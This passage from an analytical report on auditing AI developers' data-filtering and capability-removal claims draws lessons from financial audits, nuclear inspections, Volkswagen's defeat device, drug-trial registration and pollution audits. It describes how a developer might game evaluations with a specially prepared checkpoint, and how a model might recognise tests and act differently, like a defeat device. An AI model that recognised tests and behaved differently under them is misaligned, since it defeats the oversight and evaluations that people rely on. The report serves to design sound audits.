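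Auditors may also pick items by hand, such as the largest payments or the most suspicious ones. This is often the fastest way to find a problem, but the PCAOB does not allow them to project the results onto the rest of the population. Items picked by the company are an even weaker basis for generalising, because the company may have picked them for its own reasons.

If an auditor selects items but can't examine some of them, perhaps because the paperwork is missing, the PCAOB tells the auditor to assume that those items are wrong. If the audit conclusion would still hold, the auditor doesn't need to examine them. If it wouldn't, the auditor needs another way to check them and should ask what the gap implies about management's honesty.

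This rule would be demanding for the fictional developer. Suppose its auditor draws 300,000 documents under a plan that allows no hazardous ones, and the developer withholds three because they are too sensitive to show. The auditor must count all three as hazardous, so the sample no longer supports the claim. The developer may have good reasons for withholding them, and an obvious solution is to let a cleared reviewer read them on the developer's premises. Without some such check, the auditor can't treat the three as harmless or quietly replace them with other documents.

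### Written representations

At the end of an audit, management signs a letter of written representations. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* on ISA 580, the international standard for these letters, records that the board began revising the standard in 2004 partly out of concern that auditors relied too much on the letters. The revised standard makes the letters compulsory and limits what they can prove. Under the Irish version, the IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022), representations are necessary evidence but are not sufficient on their own for any of the matters they cover.

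An earlier PCAOB text gives practical reasons for requiring a letter from management even though it can't support a conclusion: the letter confirms what managers said during the audit, records that they still stand by it and reduces misunderstandings. A manager who answered a question loosely in a meeting may reconsider when asked to sign the answer. The letter also covers the assertion the auditor is least able to prove, because ISA 580 requires management to state in writing that it has given the auditor all relevant information and access, and that it has recorded all transactions.

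American auditors must obtain a similar statement that all financial records were available to them. The PCAOB's auditing interpretation *AI 28* says that no materiality limit applies to this statement. Management may leave items too small to matter out of other representations, but it may not decide which records are too small to show. A developer would be tempted to use an exception for small items, because 4,000 documents are a negligible part of its corpus by any measure of size.

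Under the PCAOB's *AS 2805*, management's refusal to sign the representation letter is a scope limitation, meaning a restriction that keeps the auditor from evidence it needs. The auditor then cannot give a clean opinion, and ordinarily gives no opinion or withdraws. It must also reconsider whether it can rely on management's other statements. International practice is at least as strict. According to Ciferi's guide to ISA 580, the auditor disclaims an opinion if management refuses to provide either of two compulsory statements, one on the preparation of the accounts and the other on the information supplied to the auditor.

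A signed letter may also turn out to be false, in which case the auditor has to resolve the contradiction and work out what else it affects. One false statement about a loan may be a mistake, but if it gives the auditor serious doubts about management's integrity, the auditor can no longer rely on any of the compulsory representations, and ISA 580 again requires a disclaimer. The signature therefore adds little proof, but it identifies who vouched for the statement and shows where the audit depended on that person's word.

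### Wirecard's trustee accounts

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 because nobody could find €1.9 billion of its cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet. EY, one of the world's four largest audit firms, had audited the company for about a decade.

Wirecard said that in countries where it had no licence, partner firms processed card payments and owed it commission. A trustee supposedly held this commission at a bank, rather than in Wirecard's own accounts, as security against refunds and other losses. An auditor could therefore ask Wirecard, the partners, the trustee or the bank about the money, but the partners and the trustee had business ties with Wirecard.

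The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, without checking directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank where much of the money was supposedly held. Prosecutors in Singapore later charged the trustee firm's director with falsifying letters about the balances.

The newspaper had published documents in 2019 that cast doubt on the partner business, and Wirecard had responded by hiring another audit firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed and could not verify about €1 billion in trustee balances. By then Wirecard had a new trustee, a lawyer in Manila, and said the money was at two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. EY received papers that appeared to confirm the new balances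 too.

The fraud was exposed in June 2020, when the two banks themselves told EY that the papers were false and said publicly that Wirecard was not a client. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY lacked sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion. On 22 June it said that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

EY called it an elaborate fraud involving several parties and argued that even the most robust audit may not uncover collusion. This is partly fair, because the two banks linked some of the forged papers to their own junior employees, so a careful auditor who wrote to the person named on the letterhead might also have received a false answer. But asking the bank through contact details the auditor has found independently is a basic procedure, and if the *Financial Times* account is right, EY could have done this at OCBC years earlier.

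American rules did not govern Wirecard's audit, and the current standard, AS 2310, came later, but it addresses the audit's weak point, which is that a trustee selected by the company may have a motive to mislead. The PCAOB also accepts as evidence an account balance that the auditor views on the bank's secure website, but a screenshot of that website emailed by the client is a poor substitute.

### Where a training corpus differs from money

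Accountants record every transaction twice. A sale on credit raises both revenue and the amount that customers owe, and when a customer pays, that debt falls and cash rises. Invented sales therefore leave an invented asset somewhere in the books. Munich prosecutors alleged that Wirecard's partner business was largely fictitious, which its former chief executive denied. If they were right, years of false profit appeared in the books as cash, which is among the easiest assets to check with someone outside the company.

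Double entry has limits even in accounting. If a company leaves out a bill, both entries are missing and the books still balance. But the supplier knows about the bill and wants its money, so the omission tends to be discovered.

A document in a training corpus usually has neither a second entry nor a counterparty. When the developer copies a web page, the original stays on the website, and the website's owner doesn't know whether anyone trained on the copy. If the developer then deletes the document from its list, the only totals that have to change are those it calculates from that list.

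The nearest thing to a second entry is computing power, because training on more text takes proportionally more of it. An auditor could compare the declared amount of text with the bill from the company that rented out the computers. This would probably reveal an undeclared training stage as large as the one O'Brien and colleagues added to their models, which was a tenth the size of pretraining, but it would not reveal a few thousand extra documents. Even if the comparison were accurate to 1%, which is optimistic, it could miss 4 million of the fictional developer's 400 million documents, far more than the 4,000 allowed under its claim.

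Financial auditors can also use size to decide what to examine. The PCAOB suggests individually checking any item that could by itself exceed the tolerable error, and auditors can find those items easily because the ledger gives an amount for each. A corpus has no comparable figure for each document, since a document's length is a poor indicator of its danger.

Several audit techniques still work on an AI developer because they don't depend on a counterparty. An auditor can still separate the assertions, draw its own sample and count withheld items against the claim. Reperformance, in which the auditor repeats a procedure the company's staff carried out, may work better on software than on paperwork. The auditor draws documents from the raw corpus, runs the developer's filter on them and checks whether the retained corpus matches the result. A mismatch would show that the filter didn't run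 as described, whether through dishonesty or a mistake. Watching an engineer run the filter is weaker evidence, since it covers only that occasion and the engineer knows they are being watched.

Outsiders can confirm only some of the developer's evidence. A publisher that licensed its archive to the developer has a contract and can say what it delivered. A cloud company can say which computers the developer rented, and the auditor should send it a blank form to list every rental in the period, instead of asking it to agree with a figure. If the developer runs its own data centres, the auditor has no such outsider to ask. There is also no outsider to confirm what text the developer copied from the open web, so for that part of the corpus the auditor has to rely on the developer's systems and signed statement.

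Brundage and colleagues want the highest of their four audit levels to rule out material deception by the company. Financial auditors ordinarily aim for less than that, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts are free of serious misstatement. They reach it with the help of banks, customers and suppliers, who keep their own records.

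## How do inspectors work when the inspected party declares the sites or runs the tests?

Inspectors often have no outside party, such as a bank or supplier, to ask for confirmation. A state tells nuclear inspectors where its uranium is, and a carmaker supplies the car for its emissions test. A drug company runs the trials of its own product, and a factory may hire the firm that measures its pollution. All four arrangements have produced seriously misleading evidence, and each remedy removed a different part of the process from the inspected party's control.

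### Declared sites and hidden ones

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons do not use their nuclear material to make them. Under the usual agreement, which follows a model from the early 1970s, a state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors then take the previous inventory, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they measure. If more is missing than measurement error can explain, the state has to account for it.

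Inspecting declared sites works well for declared material. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site, which the routine inspections did not cover.

After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN Security Council resolution required Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and the facilities connected with it. A speaker in an IAEA record from that year complained that Iraq still tried to conceal its activities. An interviewee in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations from an American government laboratory, says that any verification begins with a declaration and that Iraq's was "not the most reliable".

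The inspectors therefore needed leads from other sources. According to an IAEA account of their work, the press had speculated about secret activities for years without hard information. National governments held the little other information that existed, and they passed on edited versions. The team's first objectives included tracing a suspected enrichment programme and finding the reactor fuel that the IAEA had monitored before the war, in case Iraq had hidden it. The inspectors eventually accounted for that fuel, so the problem did not lie in the material they had already been checking.

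The IAEA calls a declaration correct if the declared material is where the state says it is, and complete if the state has no undeclared material or activities. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* identifies facility-by-facility inspection as the source of the flaw that Iraq exposed. Between 1991 and 1993 the agency's governing bodies reaffirmed its right and duty to check completeness too. In their view, the agency already had that power before Iraq, but its routine inspections had concentrated on correctness.

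Evidence from a declared site can expose an incomplete declaration, as it did in North Korea. In 1992 the country said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, but the inspectors' samples pointed to several rounds of separation. The inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing, and North Korea refused to let them visit two undeclared sites that might have held waste from the separation.

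To check routinely that declarations were complete, the IAEA needed more information and more access. In May 1997 it approved a model for an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts it declares much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also swab surfaces for the microscopic particles that enrichment leaves. A state hiding a programme now has to keep it consistent with many more records, which inspectors can compare with satellite images and trade data. A state must implement the protocol before the agency will go on to conclude that it found no sign of undeclared activities there, as Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA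 Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* explains.

The fictional developer's list of retained documents is like Iraq's declared fuel. An auditor that followed the Additional Protocol would trace other records back to the list and also ask for the right to inspect systems that the developer never declared. The auditor would still be worse off than the IAEA, because copying text into a training run leaves no dust to sample, and the auditor has no satellites or friendly intelligence services. The nearest substitute is probably the developer's own staff, which is why Brundage and colleagues treat legal protection for whistleblowers as a complement to audits.

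### The car that the manufacturer brings

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, a national authority must approve it. Under the system in force until the late 2010s, the manufacturer chose which country's authority to apply to, supplied the test car and paid the laboratory. The car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Engineers could prepare what people in the trade called a "golden car", with low-friction tyres, a fully charged battery and tape over the gaps in the bodywork. The rules were loose enough to allow much of this.

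The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official fuel consumption with what European drivers recorded on the road. It found that real consumption was about 9% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and about 42% above for cars sold in 2015. Some of the gap came from things the test left out, such as air conditioning. But the gap grew far more than changes in driving habits could explain, and most of it could arise without anyone making a false statement.

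Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers, and turned the emission controls fully on only when the signals matched a laboratory test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

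The ICCT had commissioned West Virginia University to study three diesel cars, without suspecting fraud. The university's engineers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road too. Volkswagen offered regulators other explanations for more than a year before it admitted to the software in September 2015.

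Regulators would not have caught Volkswagen by running the standard test on randomly chosen cars, because every car carried the software. The engineers found the discrepancy by changing the test conditions. But the standard test would be enough to expose the use of a golden car if someone other than the manufacturer chose which car to test.

The EU has since acted on both problems. In September 2017, it began to require on-road emissions tests for new models. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to test vehicles already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year and never fewer than five. A country with 2 million registrations has to test only 50 vehicles, but vehicles of one type are nearly identical, so a single failure can implicate thousands of others. The European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle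 that breaks the rules. The manufacturer still supplies the car for the original approval.

A developer could prepare a checkpoint for an auditor much as a carmaker prepares a golden car. It might give the auditor's copy an extra round of unlearning that the product never receives, or send a compressed version that happens to perform worse. The auditor would then have a correct score for a model that nobody uses. The model could also contain something like a defeat device, perhaps without anyone intending it, since researchers have found that capable models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Testing the deployed model instead would not solve that problem, just as buying the test car from a Volkswagen dealer would not have helped.

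An auditor can easily get a model from the market if the developer has released the weights. If customers reach the model only through the developer's servers, the auditor can open an ordinary account, but a low score may then only show that the model was trained to refuse. To rule that out, the auditor has to ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards, which again raises the question of whether that version is otherwise the same as the product. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes substitute weaker or compressed models when their servers are overloaded, or update a model partway through an evaluation, and that outsiders have limited ways to notice.

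### Trials that nobody published

Drug companies pay for and run most trials of their own drugs, so they could leave the disappointing ones unpublished. To measure how much this matters, a researcher needs a list of trials made before the results were known, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug, and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It later submits the results, including raw data that the FDA's statisticians can reanalyse.

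Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers then searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the companies when they could not find one.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
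|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered 51% of all the trials, including the unpublished ones, positive. Trial size does not explain the difference, since the unpublished trials had a median of 146 patients and the published ones 153.

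The selection also made the drugs look stronger. Turner's team measured each drug's effect as the difference between average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the spread among patients. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs the increase ranged from 11% to 69%.

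Most of the increase came from the missing trials. By the FDA's figures, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37, so leaving out the others raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37. The remaining increase, to 0.41, came from how the articles reported those trials. In 11 cases, the result the company had committed in advance to treating as the main one was not significant, and the article highlighted a better one. Nine of those articles omitted the original main result. A developer that chooses its scoring method after seeing the scores is likewise selecting what to report based on the results.

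The register also made silence informative, much as in Milgrom's model: of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had not been positive.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. They excluded articles that combined several trials, so they probably counted some published trials as unpublished. Each drug still beat a placebo when they pooled all its trials. The FDA's list covers only the trials that a company meant to use in an application, and the study looked only at drugs that won approval.

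Medical journals and lawmakers have since made registration public. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor had registered it before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law requires sponsors to publicly register most drug trials beyond the earliest stage and to post results for many of them, normally within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for only about 41% of the trials that were due. But anyone can now see which results are late, so DeVito's team could count them without the sponsors' help.

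The fictional developer could register its ten proxy tests as drug trials are registered, giving an outsider the checkpoint, questions, scoring method and threshold for each test before running it. But a drug trial is hard to hold in secret because it involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, whereas a developer can run a multiple-choice test privately in an afternoon and then register only the tests it expects to go well. Registration would work much better if the auditor wrote the questions and withheld them until the registered run, so that the developer could not try them first.

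### Who picks and pays the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required yearly outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The factory hired and paid the auditor. On paper, the safeguards included a limit of three years in a row with the same audit firm and loss of certification for false reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all said the audits were unreliable. Factories that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the scheme, cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the required samples.

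Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their experiment covered 473 factories in two regions for two years. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
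- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

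Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of the particle readings in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

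The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution under the new ones, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot fully explain the drop. Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new rules put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% when the colleges repeated the measurements.

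Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison factories. The difference was in water pollution, with no clear difference in air pollution. Part of the overall difference comes from a few extremely dirty comparison factories, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

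Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator took strong action far more often against extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when they found it below one and a half times the limit. More honest audits changed a factory's behaviour mainly where an accurate bad result was likely to lead to such action.

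The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. But this evidence is weaker than the rest because every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effects might fade over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. About 30% of the factories under the new rules filed no audit report in a given year.

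The regulator acted on the results. Its leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the evaluation. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now assigns the auditors so that neither they nor the regulator's officials can influence who audits whom.

Randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations testing frontier models for safety employ only a few hundred people in total, and many of those organisations concentrate on one kind of risk. There might be only two or three organisations to choose from when assigning an auditor to a biological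 claim.

Fixed fees would also solve only part of the problem, because AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. If an evaluator publishes an unwelcome finding, the developer may not let it test the next model before release. To copy what Gujarat did, a regulator or an industry body would have to guarantee that access whatever the evaluator reports.

Repeat checks should work better on models than on factories. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so an auditor and a college repeating the test could honestly disagree. Because a saved checkpoint doesn't change, a second team using the same questions and settings should get almost the same score. But if the developer supplied a specially prepared checkpoint, both teams would get the same wrong result.

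### What each remedy changed

| Remedy | What it changed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | The frame, by widening what a state must declare and where inspectors may go | Activities that leave no trace in any other record |
| Testing vehicles from the market | The choice of item | A product built to recognise the test |
| Trial registration | The record of tests run | Private rehearsals and results that never appear |
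| Gujarat's audit rules | The auditor's incentives | Anything the auditor has no access to |

None of these remedies could have replaced another. A well-paid, randomly assigned inspector at Iraq's declared reactors would have accurately reported that the fuel was there. A register of laboratory tests would have shown nothing wrong with Volkswagen's cars, because its cars passed them. A better list of factories would not have helped in Gujarat while auditors were inventing the readings.

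For the fictional developer, the list of checkpoints probably has to come first. An auditor cannot choose a checkpoint at random, or notice that a test result is missing, until it knows which checkpoints exist. Soon after, somebody also needs an incentive to find any checkpoints missing from the list.

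## Which removal claims can an auditor sample, and which rest on good faith?

A developer that says it filtered a capability out of its model is making at least nine assertions. An auditor can test four of them on material of its own choosing, such as its own documents and questions. It can test three more by random sampling, but only from lists and logs that the developer supplies. The remaining two are claims that something does not exist anywhere, and for those the auditor has to rely mainly on the developer's signed statement.

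| Basis | Assertion | Independent test | What the auditor must control | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's own sample | The filter catches what it should | Plant or trace outside documents and count how many get through | The choice of documents, and that nobody can single them out | Kinds of text the auditor didn't include |
| Auditor's own sample | The tested checkpoint is the deployed one | Compare the files, or compare answers from the checkpoint and the product | Questions, accounts and timing | Small changes to the product; later updates |
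| Auditor's own sample | Elicitation was strong | Repeat it with the auditor's own methods | A version that doesn't refuse, and enough time | What a better-equipped team could bring out |
| Auditor's own sample | The model has no hidden capability | Adversarial fine-tuning | The weights, or a way to train them further | Methods nobody tried |
| Developer's list | The developer trained the model on the filtered corpus | Check random documents and stretches of training against saved checkpoints | Which documents and stretches to check | Extra documents |
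| Developer's list | No later stage brought the knowledge back | Repeat the filter test on each stage's data; test checkpoints before and after | Questions, and which stages to check | Unlisted stages; what a teacher model had learned |
| Developer's list | The developer disclosed all relevant test results | Compare the results with the testing system's logs; rerun a sample | Direct access to the logs | Tests run outside the logged system |
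| Representation | The corpus shown is all that went into training | Trace storage, supplier and computing records back to the list | Which records to trace | Additions too small to leave a trace |
| Representation | Nobody is using an unfiltered copy | Trace computing and deployment records | Which records to trace | Copies on machines outside the records |

The table assumes a cooperative developer. With less access, an auditor must take more of the assertions on trust. For example, an auditor that can only send questions to a model cannot fine-tune it to test for hidden capabilities, so it would have to trust the developer that there are none. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only this kind of access, along with limited and often unverifiable information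 about the model.

### What the rejected pile can't show

A filter can reject harmless documents or let hazardous ones through. Its miss rate is the share of hazardous documents that it lets through:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{hazardous retained}}{\text{hazardous retained} + \text{hazardous rejected}}.$$

Suppose the fictional developer's filter rejected 4 million documents, 1% of the corpus. The developer lets the auditor read a random sample of the rejected documents, and one in ten is hazardous. The filter therefore caught about 400,000 hazardous documents, but the formula also needs the number it missed. The miss rate is about 1% if another 4,000 got through and about 50% if another 400,000 did. The rejected pile would be the same in both cases, so the auditor couldn't tell them apart even by reading every document in it.

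An auditor can read the documents the filter removed to work out how good the filter has to be for the developer's claim to be true. The developer claims that at most about 4,000 hazardous documents remain. Since the filter caught 400,000, it can have missed no more than about 1% of all the hazardous documents.

The same problem comes up in *DEMUN* (2026), a project that searches very large collections of scanned pages for printed music. Its first filter processed about 4 million images and flagged about 100,000, of which about 1,500 contained music. That is roughly one page in 2,600, but the project warns that the true share may be higher because the filter may have missed some. It retrained the filter from a different random starting point and found that the new version missed 1–2% of the known music pages. This test measures only the misses that vary by chance, because a kind of page that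 every version overlooks will never be among the known ones. The project ultimately relied on people who know the library well enough to be sure that it doesn't hold ten times as much music, but nobody knows 400 million web pages that well.

Even careful researchers tend to measure a filter on text that it was likely to catch. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of suspect words from 15,231 biology papers. They tested it on other papers from the same collection and on versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and it caught 98.02% of them. When they added 1,027 web documents that a language model had judged relevant, the figure rose to 98.21%. But they had picked those web documents from ones that the word list had already flagged, so it was bound to catch them all. The rise is what 1,027 guaranteed catches would produce:

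$$\frac{0.9802 \times 9{,}782 + 1{,}027}{9{,}782 + 1{,}027} \approx 0.9821.$$

The 98% figure fairly measures how the list performs on text resembling the papers it was built from, but not how much it would miss on the open web. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the same knowledge could appear there in many other forms.

Lawyers who search a company's files for evidence have argued for years about which parts of a search need validation. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) defines recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, over the entire collection. It criticises vendors and commentators for suggesting that only the machine-learning tool needs validation and not the earlier keyword search. The same mistake would overstate the recall of a two-stage filter for hazardous documents. If a word list sends 90% of the hazardous documents to a classifier, and the classifier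 catches 95% of those, the filter as a whole catches 85.5%.

### Planting documents

One direct way to measure the miss rate is to draw a random sample from the raw corpus, have experts label it and check how many of the hazardous documents the filter misses. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes reviews of legal and other documents that use random samples to estimate recall. But hazardous documents make up only about 1 in 1,000 raw documents in the example, so the experts would have to read about 300,000 to find 300 hazardous ones.

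An auditor can avoid most of that reading by supplying the hazardous documents itself:

1. Outside experts collect or write several hundred documents of the kind the filter should reject. Nobody who worked on the filter may have seen them.
2. The auditor keeps copies and mixes the documents into the raw corpus at the point where new text arrives, before any cleaning or removal of duplicates.
3. The developer runs its filter as usual, without knowing which documents are the auditor's.
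4. The auditor searches the retained corpus for its documents and counts the survivors.
5. The auditor removes the survivors before training starts.

If none of 300 planted documents survives, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the miss rate for such documents is at most about 1%, which is all the fictional developer's claim requires. Three survivors would raise the limit to about 2.6%, so more than 10,000 hazardous documents could remain in the training text.

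Planting 300 documents is far less work than reading 300,000, but the result applies only to documents like the planted ones. If 290 of the planted documents are scientific papers and 10 are forum posts, a filter that catches all 300 could still be missing up to 26% of forum posts, because ten successes are weak evidence. An auditor therefore needs to plant a few hundred documents for each form of text that matters.

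Hazardous text may also be only a small part of a longer document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* studied the removal of medical knowledge and reports that, according to its classifier, only around 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Some of the planted documents should therefore be long and harmless except for one paragraph. A filter that scores whole documents might catch every planted paper and still let many such paragraphs through.

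The developer must also be unable to recognise the planted documents. If they arrive in a folder labelled as the auditor's, an engineer who wants a good result could filter them at a stricter setting. The auditor could avoid this by running a copy of the filter on its own computers, but would then have to confirm that the developer used the same filter and threshold on the rest of the corpus.

Realistic hazardous documents planted to test a filter are dangerous to write and store. Most auditors would have to use related but harmless material, as the WMDP test does, and assume the filter treats hazardous material similarly. A government institute with cleared staff would be better placed to test that assumption.

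### Tracing documents

Tracing uses real documents that the auditor has reason to expect in the raw corpus. Many developers draw on Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. If the fictional developer says it collected all of a particular month's pages, the auditor can have experts list relevant pages from that month and look for each one in the developer's records. A listed page in the retained corpus is a miss, and one in the log of rejected documents is a catch. If a page is in neither place, the developer may never have collected it or its records may be incomplete, so tracing can also provide evidence about the completeness of the corpus. The developer need not reveal the rejected text, because the auditor can match pages by short codes calculated from their contents.

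*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of web text sorted by subject, tested its filters against outside lists in this way. A list of 30 programming websites accounted for 330,934 documents in a sample of 104 million. A simple baseline classifier found only 25.2% of those documents. For mathematics, the list had 42 websites and 16,199 documents. The best filter found 98.5% of them, and the baseline could match that only by keeping nearly half of the sample. These filters selected text to keep rather than reject, but misses are counted the same way in both cases. Anyone who examined only the programming pages that the baseline selected could not have known that it missed three-quarters of the documents from the listed sites.

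Experts can list only the websites they know, so tracing says little about obscure ones. An auditor with access to the raw corpus can partly make up for this by running a second filter of its own and comparing the catches. Suppose the second filter finds 200,000 hazardous documents, of which the developer's filter also caught 190,000, or 95%. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, the corpus contained

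$$\frac{400{,}000}{0.95} \approx 421{,}000$$

hazardous documents, and about 21,000 of them are still in the training text. Ecologists count fish in a lake in much the same way. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a more refined estimator of this kind to relevant documents that reviewers have not found yet. The assumption of independence is doubtful for filters, though. Two filters that both look for technical vocabulary will miss the same plainly worded documents, so the true number would probably be above 21,000.

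### Checking what the model was trained on

A good filter is of little use if the developer trained the model on other text. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, devised a check based on a side effect of training: for a while after training on a document, a model predicts that document unusually well. They measure the effect for a document *d* and a checkpoint *W* as

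$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unused documents} - \text{loss on } d,$$

where loss is the model's prediction error. The developer gives the auditor the training text in the order it was used, the code and a series of checkpoints. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the auditor picks some of the listed documents at random and looks for a jump in *M* at the second checkpoint. If the developer secretly skipped part of the listed text, too few documents will show the jump. The auditor can also repeat a few stretches of training and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. Choi and colleagues tried the method on fairly small language models and put the extra computing cost at as little as 1.3% of the original training.

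This check is good at detecting missing documents but bad at detecting extra ones, which are what an auditor needs to find when testing a removal claim. Extra documents don't stop the model from memorising the listed ones, and Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, note that such methods have low detection rates for added data. Repeating a stretch of training could expose a large addition. But small variations in the hardware mean that two runs never end in exactly the same weights, so the auditor has to tolerate some difference, and a small addition could hide within it. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses much less compute than retraining the whole model is nearly certain to miss a false list that differs in only a few documents. The 4,000 documents that matter in the fictional example would probably go unnoticed.

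Planted documents can also reveal whether rejected text reached the model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) describes a statistically sound way to show that a model trained on a particular text. The auditor writes a document that the filter should reject, makes, say, 1,000 versions that differ only in a random string of characters, and plants one version chosen at random. After training, the auditor measures how well the model predicts each of the 1,000 strings. If the model predicts the planted string best, the auditor has good evidence that rejected text got into training, because this would happen by luck only 1 time in 1,000. The auditor learns little from any other result, since a model may retain no trace of a document that appeared once in its training data.

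After checking the main corpus, the auditor has to repeat the work for every later stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the 89 million documents of their second stage separately. Their word list flagged 9.36% of them, up from 8.42% in the first stage, because the later text was more scientific.

Comparing test scores before and after a stage is a useful check, but a higher score doesn't always mean the knowledge came back. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to include false information. They expected scores on hazardous-knowledge tests to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions.

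Some later training stages have no fixed corpus to check. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model generates much of the text during training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that Choi and colleagues' method doesn't work when part of the data is unknown before training. To check a distilled model, an auditor would need to examine both the teacher model and the text it generated for the student.

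### From the checkpoint to the product

Tests before release typically use development checkpoints, according to a Google-supported study, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The tested model may therefore differ from the product even if nobody intends to mislead. When the developer has released the weights, the auditor can compare them directly with the checkpoint's. When customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the auditor can send the same harmless questions to the checkpoint and to the product through an ordinary account, then compare the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists a smaller model from the same family and a fine-tuned variant among the models a provider might serve instead.

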